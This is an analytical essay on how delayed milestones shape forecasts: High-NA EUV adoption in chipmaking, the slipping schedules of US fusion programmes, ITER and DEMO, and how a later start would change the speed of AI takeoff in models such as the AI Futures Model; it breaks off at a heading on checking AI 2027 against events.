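The industry is now working around another late step, ASML's High-NA EUV machines, which raise the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55. This lowers the theoretical half-pitch limit for a single exposure from 10 nm to 6 nm, though in practice the older machines stop at about 14 nm. For smaller features, a chip maker needs either High-NA or several exposures. Levinson, quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Multi-Patterning EUV Vs. High-NA EUV*, said everyone would prefer single exposures on the existing machines, then High-NA, then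 multiple patterning.

Intel has roughly followed that order. Intel and ASML planned to support High-NA production in 2025. In July 2026 Intel became the first company to ship a high-volume processor made partly with High-NA, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). The machines print only certain layers of some of the processors. Intel has also qualified those layers on the older machines, with matching yields, so a High-NA breakdown would not stop production. ASML (2026) reported that High-NA machines had processed more than a million wafers by September, although that total includes testing and research.

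Most of Intel's competitors have chosen to use multiple patterning before adopting High-NA. TSMC is leaving High-NA out of its 1.4 nm generation and intends to use it in volume production from 2030, according to ASML (2026). *Samsung pushes adoption of most advanced chipmaking machines to 1nm* (Shaik, 2026) reports that Samsung's contract chip-making business will make its 2 nm and 1.4 nm generations with several exposures on older EUV machines, and will wait until the 1 nm generation, around 2030, to use High-NA. *Samsung keeps High-NA EUV rollout cautious as foundry profitability remains the focus* (Chen, 2026) attributes the wait more to money than to yield, since the business is trying to return to profit. Memory chip makers plan to move sooner, with Samsung using High-NA for memory by 2028, according to ASML (2026), and SK hynix by the same year, according to Park and Hwang.

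Cost explains much of the split. A High-NA machine costs about $380 million, and one exposure on it can cost up to 2.5 times as much as one on an older EUV machine, according to IBM researchers cited in TweakTown's *TSMC could skip High-NA EUV for its next-gen A14 process for cost-efficiency*. At that ratio, one High-NA exposure costs more than two older exposures but less than three. The break-even point is somewhat below 2.5 older exposures, because each extra exposure also requires extra etching. TSMC says it can reach 1.4 nm without High-NA while keeping the number of processing steps about the same, which fits this arithmetic.

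High-NA machines also print a field only half as large per exposure, so makers of very large chips, such as those for AI data centres, may have to stitch two exposures together. Masks twice as wide would solve this and could raise output by 40%, according to Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML’s $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026). ASML and TSMC are aiming for a pilot line for these masks by 2031 and production by 2033. Those dates depend on mask makers, inspection equipment and factory automation all moving to the new size together, which makes the larger mask a conjunctive step, as 450 mm wafers were.

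### Why the industry could substitute

The roadmap's target was a feature size, which chip makers could meet with any machine able to print it. The ITRS contributors deliberately avoided naming definite solutions and described those they listed as illustrations. A chip maker that reached 22 nm by an unlisted method still met the target, so there was no need to argue afterwards about whether immersion lithography counted.

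The industry also funded several methods at once. For the 45 nm node, the 2001 chart lists EUV, electron projection, maskless writing and three methods that each had support in only one region. Of these, only EUV became mainstream in chipmaking. A French research centre, CEA-Leti, cancelled its programme for writing patterns directly with electron beams, and 157 nm light, which the 2001 contributors had expected to use before EUV, never reached volume production. Immersion, the method that did work at 45 nm, was not on the list. A forecaster who counted the listed methods in 2001 would therefore have learned little about which one would succeed, and the chance that someone would find another mattered more. Immersion was quick to add because it kept the same 193 nm light and much of the equipment around it.

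Sales of each generation of chips also paid for the next one, including its extra exposures. The roadmap assumed that the market would grow by about 17% a year. Europe's Mars rover, by contrast, yields nothing until it lands, so governments have had to decide again after each delay to keep paying for it.

The industry had an agreed target for clock frequency and the same revenue to pursue it, but missed the target because every way of running the same transistors faster at a fixed voltage produced more heat. Money and agreement help only where another route is physically possible. Beyond that, the three causes are hard to separate, because all were present throughout and there is only one chip industry to study.

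### Did only the names survive?

A sceptic can reply that the industry kept to its roadmap by renaming things. IEEE warns that the names of processor generations do not match their half-pitches. The "7 nm" generation of 2018, for example, had a half-pitch of 18 nm and a gate length (the length of the switch inside each transistor) of 20 nm. In 2021 Intel began calling an improved version of its 10 nm process "Intel 7".

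In 2001 a node meant the half-pitch of a memory chip, and that definition still allows a fair test. The half-pitch fell from 130 nm in 2001 to 18 nm in 2018, a pace multiplier of 0.98 against the plan, which was to shrink it to 0.7 times its size every three years. So the sceptic is wrong about the half-pitch up to 2018, whatever companies called their products, but right about the gate length, which was meant to reach 20 nm in about 2009 and got there nine years late.

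From 2018 the sceptic's case is much stronger. In the 2020 roadmap, the names of processor generations shrink by a factor of ten, from "7" in 2018 to "0.7 eq" in 2034. Over the same years the finest half-pitch on a processor falls only from 18 nm to 8 nm, and it stops falling in 2028, two generations before the names stop shrinking. For memory chips the planned fall is from 18 nm to 7.7 nm, a pace multiplier of 0.45 against the 2001 rate. Using the names as milestones would therefore make the roadmap look on schedule, even though the half-pitch is shrinking at less than half its earlier pace.

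Smaller features were a means of putting more on a chip and making each function cheaper. IEEE (2023) projects that the area of each device will shrink faster than its features, and the 2020 edition has processor makers turning to stacked, three-dimensional designs from 2031. If that works, the industry will again have found another way to reach the same goals. The roadmap's founding premise was that the cost of each function would fall by about 25% a year, and checking whether that has held requires cost figures.

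## Fusion: a serial programme and its re-planning

Governments planned fusion power as a single series of machines, each meant to supply the knowledge needed for the next, so a delay to one delayed all the later ones. Chip makers, by contrast, could work around a late machine because several methods led to the same feature size.

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy, as in the Sun. The easiest fuel to fuse is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. It must be heated above about 100 million degrees Celsius. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas of separate electrons and nuclei, and it loses its heat if it touches a wall. Most public programmes therefore use magnets to hold the plasma in a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber. Soviet physicists had great success with tokamaks in the late 1960s.

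Under the public plans, physicists first learn to heat and hold a plasma in experimental machines. They then build a larger machine to study a burning plasma, one kept hot by its own fusion reactions. Next, a demonstration plant produces electricity and its own tritium, and after that companies build commercial plants.

Fusion machines are built one after another because designers need measurements from each to decide the size of the next, and the steps are large. ITER, the burning-plasma machine now under construction in France, has nearly ten times the volume and weight of any earlier tokamak. Governments also want proof before they pay for the next stage. GAO's *Fusion* (1979), a report on the American programme, said that nobody could judge fusion's commercial potential until scientists and engineers had shown that it worked. Officials thought fusion would then take at least two more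 decades to supply a significant share of the country's energy.

A line like this has no slack, and every gap between machines is an occasion for governments to stop paying.

### The 1976 plan and the 1980 Act

In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which soon became part of the Department of Energy, published a plan for reaching a demonstration fusion plant. It had five versions, each with a different level of funding. At the lowest level, the country might never build a practical plant. A moderate effort would finish a demonstration plant in 2005, an "aggressive" one called Logic III in 1998, and the two most expensive in 1993 and 1990. The plan's dates were therefore forecasts conditional on funding.

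*Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean, 2004) traces what became of the plan. Dean ran a magnetic fusion division at the Department of Energy in the 1970s and later headed Fusion Power Associates, a non-profit foundation. Dean's chart of Logic III shows three more test machines between the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) at Princeton and the demonstration plant. The United States built TFTR but none of the other three.

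On 7 October 1980 President Carter signed the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act, which set the goal of a demonstration plant around the end of the century and described a 20-year effort costing $20 billion. Congress still had to vote the money every year. President Reagan took office three months later and declared the energy crisis over, and the Act's provisions were never carried out. The plan needed about $1 billion a year on average, but in 1997 the programme received $225 million, even though prices had nearly doubled since 1980.

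In 1990 an advisory committee proposed a new plan, with a demonstration plant in 2025. The plan assumed a new machine to study burning plasmas and a budget that would rise from $318 million to $620 million by 1996. Congress provided $244 million in 1996, and the machine was not built. Congress told the department to stop running the programme to a schedule, and also had it shut down TFTR and withdraw from ITER.

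| When the forecast was current | Demonstration plant expected | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s | within 10 years | 10 |
| 1976 | about 2000 | 24 |
| 1990 | 2025 | 35 |
| 1996 | no date | – |

The expected wait grew with each forecast. The roadmap that American fusion researchers drew up in the late 1990s listed the steps and the criteria for moving between them but gave no timetable.

### Was the forecast wrong, or only its condition?

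Defenders of the 1976 plan can say that it did not fail, because its date for a plant depended on a certain amount of funding that never came. Dean made this case in 2002 in *Fifty years of U.S. fusion research*, arguing that fusion had been ready for engineering development for more than 20 years and blaming "a weak-willed government".

The logic is sound because events can test a conditional forecast only when its condition holds. The years since 1981 are weak evidence that a demonstration plant is impossible, because the country never tried to build one. Funding came closest to the plan's lowest-funded version, and the outcome so far fits that version too.

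The steps that did get money are better evidence about the 2000 date, and they also ran late. GAO found in 1979 that predictions of breakeven, the point at which fusion releases as much energy as it took to create the conditions for it, had repeatedly been too optimistic. When one design ran into trouble, researchers moved to another and their milestones slipped. In the six years to 1979, the government had spent nearly one and a half times as much on fusion as in the previous 23 years, and scientists expected breakeven by the mid-1980s. The best deuterium–tritium result from a tokamak of that generation came in 1997, when the Joint European Torus (JET) in England produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 24 megawatts of heating.

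Laser fusion is a useful comparison because the American weapons programme paid for it, and its budget held up much better. In 2004 the National Ignition Facility in California was due to ignite a fuel pellet in about 2010. In December 2022, about twelve years late, it first got more energy out of a pellet than the lasers delivered.

If Logic III had been fully funded but TFTR's three successors and the demonstration plant had each run three years late, the plant would have opened in about 2010 instead of 1998. Delays of two or three years per machine are modest compared with those of JET or the laser, so 1998 was probably too early whatever Congress did.

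Dean's side can reply that tight budgets also slowed the machines that were funded. Dean thought the burning-plasma machine proposed in 1990 would probably have succeeded by 2004 if the country had built it. The budget cuts also fell hardest on engineering, so some of the problems that remain today are ones nobody had the money to work on. The lack of money explains why the United States has no demonstration plant, but it doesn't justify the forecast date of 2000. ERDA's plan would have been more useful as a forecast if it had also included the probability of each level of funding.

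### ITER's moving start

ITER began with a summit between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985. Its members are now China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States, which rejoined in 2003. The aim is to get 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating for 400 seconds at a time, though ITER will not generate electricity.

ITER was originally due to begin operating in 2016. In 2011 the start moved to 2019, in 2012 to 2020, in 2016 to December 2025, and in 2024 to 2034. Each new date was eight to ten years away when it was set.

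The latest delay had several causes. The pandemic closed factories, welding distorted the joints of the vacuum vessel (the steel chamber that will surround the plasma), corrosion cracked the pipes that cool the thermal shield, and the French nuclear regulator halted assembly. *The ITER Project* (Barabaschi, 2025) also lists "unrealistic plans". Pietro Barabaschi, ITER's director-general, had already said in 2023 that the project would have missed its 2025 date even without the cracks, the bad joints or the pandemic. A forecaster should therefore treat the delay as a sign of general slowness rather than a run of bad luck.

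### How nine years became four

In July 2024 ITER presented a new schedule to replace the one its council had adopted in 2016. ITER (2024) gives both sets of dates.

| | 2016 plan | 2024 plan | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of operation | 2025 | 2034 | 9 years |
| Deuterium–deuterium fusion | about 2035 | 2035 | about none |
| Full magnetic energy | 2033 | 2036 | 3 years |
| Deuterium–tritium operation | 2035 | 2039 | 4 years |

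Under the old plan, deuterium–tritium operation came ten years after the start; under the new one, it comes five years after. The start moved nine years later, so deuterium–tritium operation slipped by four years.

The interval shrank because the two starts are different events. In 2025 engineers would have run a brief test with plain hydrogen and a current of 100 kiloamperes, 1/150 of the machine's full current. The divertor, which removes the plasma's waste heat, and the blocks that shield the vessel would not have been ready to install. Engineers would then have spent years installing parts and running the machine in four stages. Barabaschi called that first plasma "rather symbolic", according to Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*.

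While the vessel was late, suppliers went on making the other parts, so by 2024 it made sense to install them before the first run. Under the new plan, the machine starts with its divertor and shield blocks in place and reaches full current during a 27-month research period. The start slipped by nine years partly because work that used to come after it now comes before.

For this reason, ITER cautions that the two plans cannot be directly compared, as World Nuclear News reports in *ITER's proposed new timeline*. The warning is fair for the first row of the table, but full magnetic energy and deuterium–tritium operation mean much the same in both plans, and they slipped by three and four years respectively. Physics World's "decade-long delay" is accurate for the machine's start-up but overstates the delay to a burning plasma.

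The new plan has drawbacks of its own. A late divertor would now delay the first plasma, which it would not have done under the old plan. The start therefore depends on more parts being ready together, which increases merge bias. In response, ITER will test some of the magnets at their working temperature before installing them and use a temporary inner wall to protect the vessel during the early runs. Outsiders will also have to wait until at least 2034 for a plasma to show whether the basic machine works, which the old plan would have tested in 2025.

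The four years are also the difference between two forecast dates, neither of which has arrived. In 2016, deuterium–tritium operation was forecast to be 19 years away. Eight years later it was forecast to be 15 years away, so the project had come only four years closer, a pace multiplier of 0.5. If that pace continued, the remaining 15 years would take 30, and deuterium–tritium operation would begin in 2054.

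### ITER in 2026

So far the project has done much better than that. ITER (2025) reported that it was slightly ahead of its new schedule and spending less than planned in both 2024 and 2025. In late November 2026 crews installed the seventh of the nine modules that make up the machine's core. According to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026), that put the work about six months ahead of plan.

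The first module went in on 10 April 2025, so the next six took a little over three months each on average. At that rate, the last two would be in place by about June 2027, which fits the official forecast of spring or the second quarter.

Six months is a small lead with eight years still to go, and after so many missed dates the planners had good reason to leave room in the schedule. The lead helps with later dates only if the next job, aligning the modules and welding them into one sealed vessel, can also start early. ITER has had trouble before with the joints between the vessel's sectors.

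Funding could still be a problem. Barabaschi said in 2024 that the delay would add €5 billion to the cost. *Brussels bets on fusion power* (Feore, 2026) reports that in October 2025 the European Court of Auditors put the estimated cost of Europe's contribution at €25.8 billion, up by €4.2 billion, and questioned whether the EU could meet its commitments.

### Loosening the link to DEMO

Europe wants to build a demonstration plant, DEMO, after ITER. EUROfusion, the consortium of European fusion laboratories, published a roadmap in 2012 that ran from JET to ITER to DEMO. Under that roadmap, a four-year slip at ITER would delay DEMO by four years.

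In October 2023 EUROfusion's A. Donné told a conference in London that this sequential approach needed revising because of delays to ITER and three other research machines. *Resoconto FEC23* (Vlad, 2023) reproduces the slides. The main change was to work on DEMO's remaining technical problems alongside ITER instead of after it. A Euratom presentation by Righi puts DEMO's engineering design in 2030–2040 and its construction after 2040, so most of the design work would come before ITER burns any tritium.

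ITER would not have solved some of those problems anyway. *European Strategy for Fusion* (Maviglia and Federici, 2025) lists several, the most serious being the supply of tritium. A plant producing 1,000 megawatts of fusion power uses 55.8 kilograms of tritium a year, far more than outside suppliers could provide. DEMO therefore has to make its own from the first day in a breeding blanket, a lining where neutrons from the plasma turn lithium into tritium. Nobody has built or tested such a blanket. ITER will test small blanket modules, which Maviglia and Federici consider important but not sufficient.

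The old roadmap was therefore wrong about DEMO's dependencies in two ways. It made work on materials and blankets wait for ITER unnecessarily, and it included no machine to prove the blanket before DEMO relied on it. A delay at ITER would have hidden the second mistake, because people would have blamed ITER for DEMO's lateness.

Starting DEMO's design before ITER's results arrive brings DEMO forward, but it does not protect DEMO from further delay at ITER. Suppose ITER produces the results that DEMO's designers need in 2041, and the design takes ten years. If the designers wait for the results, construction starts in 2051. If they begin in 2030, the design is ready in 2040, and construction can start in 2041 unless the results show that the design is wrong. Suppose there is a 40% chance of that, and fixing the design takes five years. Construction then starts in 2043 on average, eight years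 sooner than if the designers had waited. But if ITER slips by four more years, both dates move by four years, because construction needs ITER's results either way.

Breaking that link requires building a plant without waiting for ITER, which European planners are also considering. Maviglia and Federici describe a pilot plant, built in parallel with ITER, that would produce both electricity and tritium and remove the need for a separate prototype before commercial plants. They also describe a small tokamak that would bombard blanket parts with neutrons and need less than about two kilograms of tritium a year. The pilot plant would be risky to build because the physics of large plasmas is still uncertain enough to limit what engineers can design. Maviglia and Federici still call ITER's mission fundamental.

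On 2 December 2026 the European Commission adopted part of this approach in the EU's first fusion strategy. The Commission's *First EU Fusion Strategy seeks to deliver a Moonshot ambition* (2026) proposes a magnetic fusion pilot plant and a laser fusion facility, to be developed in parallel with ITER. The Commission wants both running by the early 2030s, which could be before ITER starts. But interested member states have to pay for them, and nobody has chosen the sites, a decision that once deadlocked ITER's partners for 18 months.

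According to Feore, neither facility would generate electricity, so the Commission's pilot plant would do less than the one EUROfusion's planners had in mind. By 2034, the strategy's main date, the Commission intends to have ready the regulation, finance and industrial support that companies need before they build the first plants. World Nuclear News' *EU launches fusion energy strategy* (2026) quotes the aim of speeding up "EU fusion commercialisation by 2034", which is easy to misread as a date for the plants themselves.

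### Companies that are not waiting

Private fusion companies set their dates independently of ITER. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, planned in 2021 to have its test tokamak, SPARC, running in 2025. By 2025 it expected that in 2027 SPARC would produce more power than its heating supplies. It still aimed to have its first power plant in the early 2030s and had already chosen a site in Virginia. Helion, also American, agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with electricity from 2028, and began building the plant in 2025 while still testing the machine meant to prove the design. In Germany, Proxima Fusion plans a power plant at a former nuclear site in Gundremmingen. It would be a stellarator, a relative of the tokamak with twisted magnets, according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry leaders call for EU long-term plan*.

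These companies also plan a test machine before each plant, but they overlap the stages much more than governments did. A company that picks a site before its test machine works can absorb a delay of a year or two in the test. If the test fails, the company loses what it spent on the site.

In an industry survey, 88% of fusion companies expected the first fusion plant to supply the grid in the 2030s or earlier, according to The European Files' *Bringing fusion energy to the grid*. Companies that need investors have a reason to be optimistic. But the forecast is for the first plant anyone builds, so it can be right even if most companies miss their own dates. If 20 companies each had an independent 5% chance of supplying the grid by 2040, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 64%.

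The companies' chances are not independent, because most of them plan to burn tritium and therefore need a breeding blanket, as DEMO does. Suppose there is a 50% chance that somebody has a working blanket in time, and that each company has a 10% chance of succeeding if so and no chance otherwise. Each company's overall chance is still 5%, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 44%. If one company raised its chance of succeeding with a working blanket from 10% to 50%, the chance of at least one success would rise only to 47%. If a public test facility raised the chance of a working blanket from 50% to 75%, it would rise to 66%.

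## Why a later start changes the speed of AI takeoff

AI systems can do some of the work of designing their successors, because they write code and run experiments for the companies that build the next generation. A fusion machine supplies measurements for its successor, but engineers still have to do the design work. Forecasts of AI takeoff depend on this feedback and on how fast companies are adding chips and researchers when takeoff begins. A delay to the first milestone can change that rate, and therefore how long the later stages take.

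The AI Futures Project, the group that published *AI 2027*, forecasts four milestones:

- Automated Coder (AC) is AI for which a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have the best human researchers working without AI.
- Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
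- Superintelligence is AI whose lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median professional.

Takeoff runs from the first of these to the last, and in *AI 2027* it takes about a year. Eli Lifland, who worked on the scenario, explained the calculation in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP. The team estimated how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI, then divided by how much AI would speed them up. If a step would take humans three years and AI makes research five times as fast, it takes about seven months. The team assumed that the company got no new chips during takeoff, and nothing else in the calculation depended on the date. A one-year delay to automated coding would therefore have simply delayed superintelligence by a year as well.

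### The feedback in the AI Futures Model

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced that calculation with a simulation in which the company keeps adding chips and staff. It measures progress by effective compute, the computing power used to train a model multiplied by software efficiency. Software efficiency rises tenfold if new methods let a company train an equally good model with a tenth of the computing power.

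LessWrong, an online forum, carried the same post as *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), and a summary in the comments there describes the loop:

1. As effective compute rises, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks. The share follows an S-shaped curve.
2. Human and AI coders, together with the chips set aside for experiments, determine how many experiments the company can run.
3. Research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, determines how much the company learns from each. By default, a top human researcher's taste is worth 3.7 times a median researcher's. AI's taste improves as effective compute rises.
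4. The number of experiments multiplied by taste gives research effort, which raises software efficiency.
5. Higher software efficiency raises effective compute, and the loop repeats.

Software gets harder to improve as it gets better. If S is software efficiency, its growth rate is research effort divided by S^β. The larger β is, the faster ideas get harder to find.

After all coding is automated, the need for chips to run experiments still limits the speed of research. Lifland recalled that even infinite coding labour would speed up research only about 15 times in the model. Further speed has to come from better research taste or more chips. The model assumes that chips and human staff grow on a fixed timetable, so the amount of each depends on the date.

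### Whether the loop can run on its own

Suppose that after AC only research taste improves. If each doubling of S multiplies taste by 2^m, the growth rate of S is proportional to S^m / S^β, or S^(m − β). Growth accelerates by itself if m is greater than β, and otherwise it slows down. Since S has to double 1/m times to double the speed of research, each doubling of research speed takes b times as long as the one before, where

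b = 2^(β/m − 1).

In the model's median case, β is 0.315 and m is 0.248, so b is 1.2. The method behind *AI 2027* implied that b was about 0.7. If the first doubling takes three months, ten doublings take less than ten months when b is 0.7 and about six and a half years when b is 1.2.

A loop that accelerates by itself finishes before the supply of chips can change much. A loop that slows down needs new chips and people to keep going, and how many it gets depends on the year, so its start date matters much more. Successive doublings got faster in 38% of the team's simulations, and in 17% they sped up at least as sharply as in *AI 2027*.

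### How fast chips and researchers will grow

The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown 4.8-fold a year, according to *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, from the research group Epoch AI. Part of that growth comes from longer runs. With run length held fixed, computing power has grown only 3.2-fold a year. If companies are unwilling to train for longer than a year, growth falls to the lower rate once runs reach that length, which Epoch AI expects in about March 2029, with a 90% range from February 2028 to November 2030.

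Thomas Kwa of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, presented a forecast in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Kwa's assumptions about chips follow Epoch AI's estimates in the near term and approximate the AI Futures Model's after 2030.

| Input | Yearly growth to about 2029 | Yearly growth afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs (Epoch AI) | 4.8-fold | 3.2-fold |
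| Computing power (METR) | 2.6-fold | 2-fold in 2030, falling to 1.25-fold by 2058 |
| Human researchers (METR) | 2-fold | 1.1-fold |

Lifland expects a slowdown because he thinks companies cannot keep raising investment and chip production at the present rate unless AI has already automated a good deal of work. The same goes for hiring. Lifland guessed that Anthropic had been at least tripling its research staff each year, a rate nobody could sustain into the 2030s. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* finds that present trends in investment, hardware, data and energy could feasibly continue until 2030, and lists a change in investor sentiment among the most likely reasons they might not. So these sources broadly agree about this decade, and the slowdown is mostly a forecast for the 2030s.

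Slower growth in inputs slows progress both directly, through training compute, and indirectly, through software. Suppose β is 0.5 and a company's training compute and research effort both double every year. Software efficiency S then quadruples every year, because S^0.5 grows in proportion to research effort, and effective compute grows eightfold. If both inputs grow 1.4-fold instead, software efficiency doubles and effective compute grows 2.8-fold. A stage that needs twelve doublings of effective compute takes four years in the first case and eight in the second, before counting any extra help from AI.

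*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) applies similar reasoning to OpenAI's projections of its compute spending. If the compute slowdown happens, AI that succeeds half the time at tasks that take people a month arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. The delays grow with task length, so the timeline stretches more than it shifts. This result depends on the assumption that software progress comes from spending on compute, which rules out a self-accelerating loop.

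The slowdown also gives AC forecasts a long tail, because if AC doesn't arrive during the years of fast growth, the same increase in effective compute takes much longer. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) each gave a date by which AC had a 50% chance of arriving, assuming that companies go as fast as they technically can. Kokotajlo's date was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland also gave a 10% chance that AC would arrive after October 2070.

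### Why a late takeoff may be slow

A commenter on LessWrong noticed that a setting meant to affect only the date of AC also lengthened takeoff, from 2.7 years to more than four. A member of the AI Futures team suspected that the later start was responsible, because the supply of chips would be growing more slowly by then. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports a test of this explanation. Changing the original setting put AC in January 2040 and superintelligence in March 2044. Changing the current speed of progress in coding instead put AC in December 2039 and superintelligence in February 2044. Takeoff lasted four years and two months in both cases.

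The test can't separate the effect of a late start from the effect of a higher compute requirement. Both settings delay AC by raising the effective compute it requires, so two runs with the same start date also have nearly the same requirement. The team member acknowledged that the requirement affects takeoff in its own right, but guessed that the growth of chips mattered more.

A late start is also evidence about how hard the rest will be. If AC arrives soon, it needed relatively little computing power and research, and the later milestones probably need relatively little too. In the team's simulations where AI coders outperformed humans by 2027, the loop accelerated more sharply than in *AI 2027* 35% of the time, compared with 17% across all simulations. A forecaster who sees AC slip should therefore expect a slower takeoff, even if computing power keeps growing at the same rate. The inference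 fails if the delay had nothing to do with difficulty, for example if a government ordered a pause.

The link between when takeoff starts and how long it lasts makes published dates easy to misread. In the interview, Lifland's median date was 2032 for AC and 2035 for TED-AI, but his median time between them was only about 1.25 years. He attributed the difference to the long tails of both forecasts. A few very late and very slow cases push the second date back, so subtracting one median date from the other overstates the typical wait.

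Simply rescaling a scenario's dates can also mislead. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expected that progress, before counting any speed-up from AI, would be slower than the rescaled dates imply, because training compute and human labour would grow more slowly.

### Why a late takeoff may be fast

Companies that start takeoff later will own more chips. On METR's assumptions, they will have more than 25 times as much computing power in 2035 as in 2030. In METR's simulations, each human or AI coder has much less computing power than today if AI automates research by about 2030, but about as much as today if automation comes around 2035. With a later start, a shortage of chips for experiments should therefore hold research back less.

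In the AI Futures Model, however, harder research problems offset much of this advantage. While companies wait for AC, they use their growing stock of chips to improve their software, which makes further improvements harder to find. If research effort has been growing steadily, this difficulty, S^β, has grown with it, and software improves no faster than before. In that case, the recent growth in chips matters more than the number installed.

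A pause in software research would change this. Suppose that companies stop improving their software for two years while their stock of chips doubles each year, and that research effort is proportional to chips. When they restart, they can put four times the effort into problems no harder than before, so software at first improves four times as fast. The published forecasts leave this case out because they assume nobody deliberately slows down.

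AI could also speed up the design and manufacture of chips. The AI Futures Model leaves out this feedback, as well as the effect of a faster-growing economy on chip production, and its team says it therefore underestimates the probability of takeoffs of less than ten years. With Lifland's settings, the median simulation took five years to get from AC to superintelligence, but Lifland's own estimate was two years, with a one-in-five chance of ten or more. In August 2026 Lifland named automated chip research, chip production and economic activity as the main reasons for expecting a faster takeoff than the model predicts.

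Other models include these feedbacks. Tom Davidson's earlier takeoff report, published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimates how long takeoff lasts by dividing the distance AI has to cover by a speed that includes both software and hardware research. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of the economy, feeds economic growth back into investment in AI and then into computing power. According to the AI Futures team, neither model's developers claim that it describes the period after full automation well.

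Factories take years to build, so automated chip production would do little to speed up a takeoff that lasts a few months. It would shorten long takeoffs, which mostly start late, and so narrow the gap in speed between early and late takeoffs. Late takeoffs would be faster than early ones only if automated production added more growth than was lost when investors stopped funding it, and none of these sources gives an estimate showing that it would. So if takeoff starts in the 2030s, a slower one is better supported, unless companies have been holding back software research.

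That judgement depends on m staying below β. If taste improves fast enough to push m above β, takeoff will be quick whenever it starts. The evidence on taste is thin. Lifland said in the interview that almost nobody had publicly studied how quickly AI improves at it. By August 2026, Lifland had raised the estimate of that rate from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale because of a still-unpublished evaluation.

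### The August 2026 changes

Lifland and colleagues also made a change in August that lengthens the shortest takeoffs. In the earlier version, a software improvement raised AI's abilities as soon as researchers found it. But a company has to train a new model before it benefits from most improvements, so the new version also simulates the training run.

In the example with a b of 0.7, the ten doublings take less than ten months in total, and the last takes under four days, which is far too short to train a large model. If each doubling needs a new model that takes at least two months to train (an invented figure), the ten doublings take 21 months. The same minimum changes nothing when b is 1.2, because every doubling already takes three months or more.

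To account for sequential steps the model may have missed, Halstead set a six-month minimum on the time from AC to TED-AI in a quarter of the simulations. To allow for the automation of chip production, Halstead also capped the length of each simulated takeoff at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, choosing at random. The minimum mostly affects early starts, which have the fastest takeoffs in the model, and the caps mostly affect late ones. Together they make the length of takeoff depend less on when it starts. Halstead chose these figures by judgement, so they are not evidence that the dependence is weak.

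### Objections to the model's structure

Kwa objected that the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters and changing just one of them could move AC from 2028 to 2049. This parameter controls whether each doubling of the time horizon, the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, is easier than the last. Kwa doubted that anyone could estimate this parameter well, because it is unclear what a time horizon of several years means.

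Kwa's own model has eight parameters and omits both the time horizon and a separate measure of research taste. AI never automates research completely in the model, so human work is always the bottleneck. Even with these cautious assumptions and the slowdown in the table, AI automates 99% of AI research in 2032 in the median simulation, and research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. Automated labour more than makes up for slower hiring. The model can't be used to determine how long takeoff lasts, because without research taste it doesn't cover the period after SAR.

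When a commenter on LessWrong raised similar doubts, the AI Futures team replied that only a few parameters matter much and that the time horizon is used only to set how much effective compute AC requires. They said they had wanted to estimate that in other ways too but ran out of time. In August 2026 they added two other ways, based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their programmers. They now give the most weight to the programmer speed-up, because people disagree less about how large a speed-up AC would imply. This answers much of Kwa's objection about the start date, but research taste is still as hard to measure.

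Another commenter thought the team should not have tied progress before AC to computing power at all. They expected a straight line through past progress to predict better than an adjustment for slower investment, just as Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip, followed time more closely than it followed industry spending. If so, slower growth in chips would delay AC much less than the model implies. A reply cited a 2013 comparison of 62 technologies by Nagy and colleagues, in which progress followed cumulative production slightly more closely than time. Production usually grows exponentially, which makes its effect hard to separate from that of time, so past data cannot show what happens when that growth stops.

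A third critic argued that recent progress is only temporarily fast. In the critic's view, companies have turned to methods that are much more expensive to scale up, but they started from such a low base that the first increases were affordable. The critic quoted Toby Ord's estimate that companies had expanded reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would be unaffordable. If so, a late takeoff would begin after the affordable gains had run out. The team answered that they had already allowed for this by assuming a slower trend than the most recent one, and that simple extrapolations had a good record. The reply is reasonable for the date of AC, but assuming a somewhat slower trend does not account for one that runs out.

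The slowdown matters less if takeoff starts soon, and the team has been moving its forecast of the start earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the August update moved it to November 2027. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) now forecasts SAR in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Takeoff would then begin while companies were still adding chips and staff at close to today's rates.

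## AI 2027 checked against events

*AI 2027* gives a month or season for almost every step, and its authors have kept comparing those dates with events. By their own account, progress was well behind the scenario in February 2026 and closer to it in August. In November it was ahead on one important measure.

### The scenario as a chain of dates

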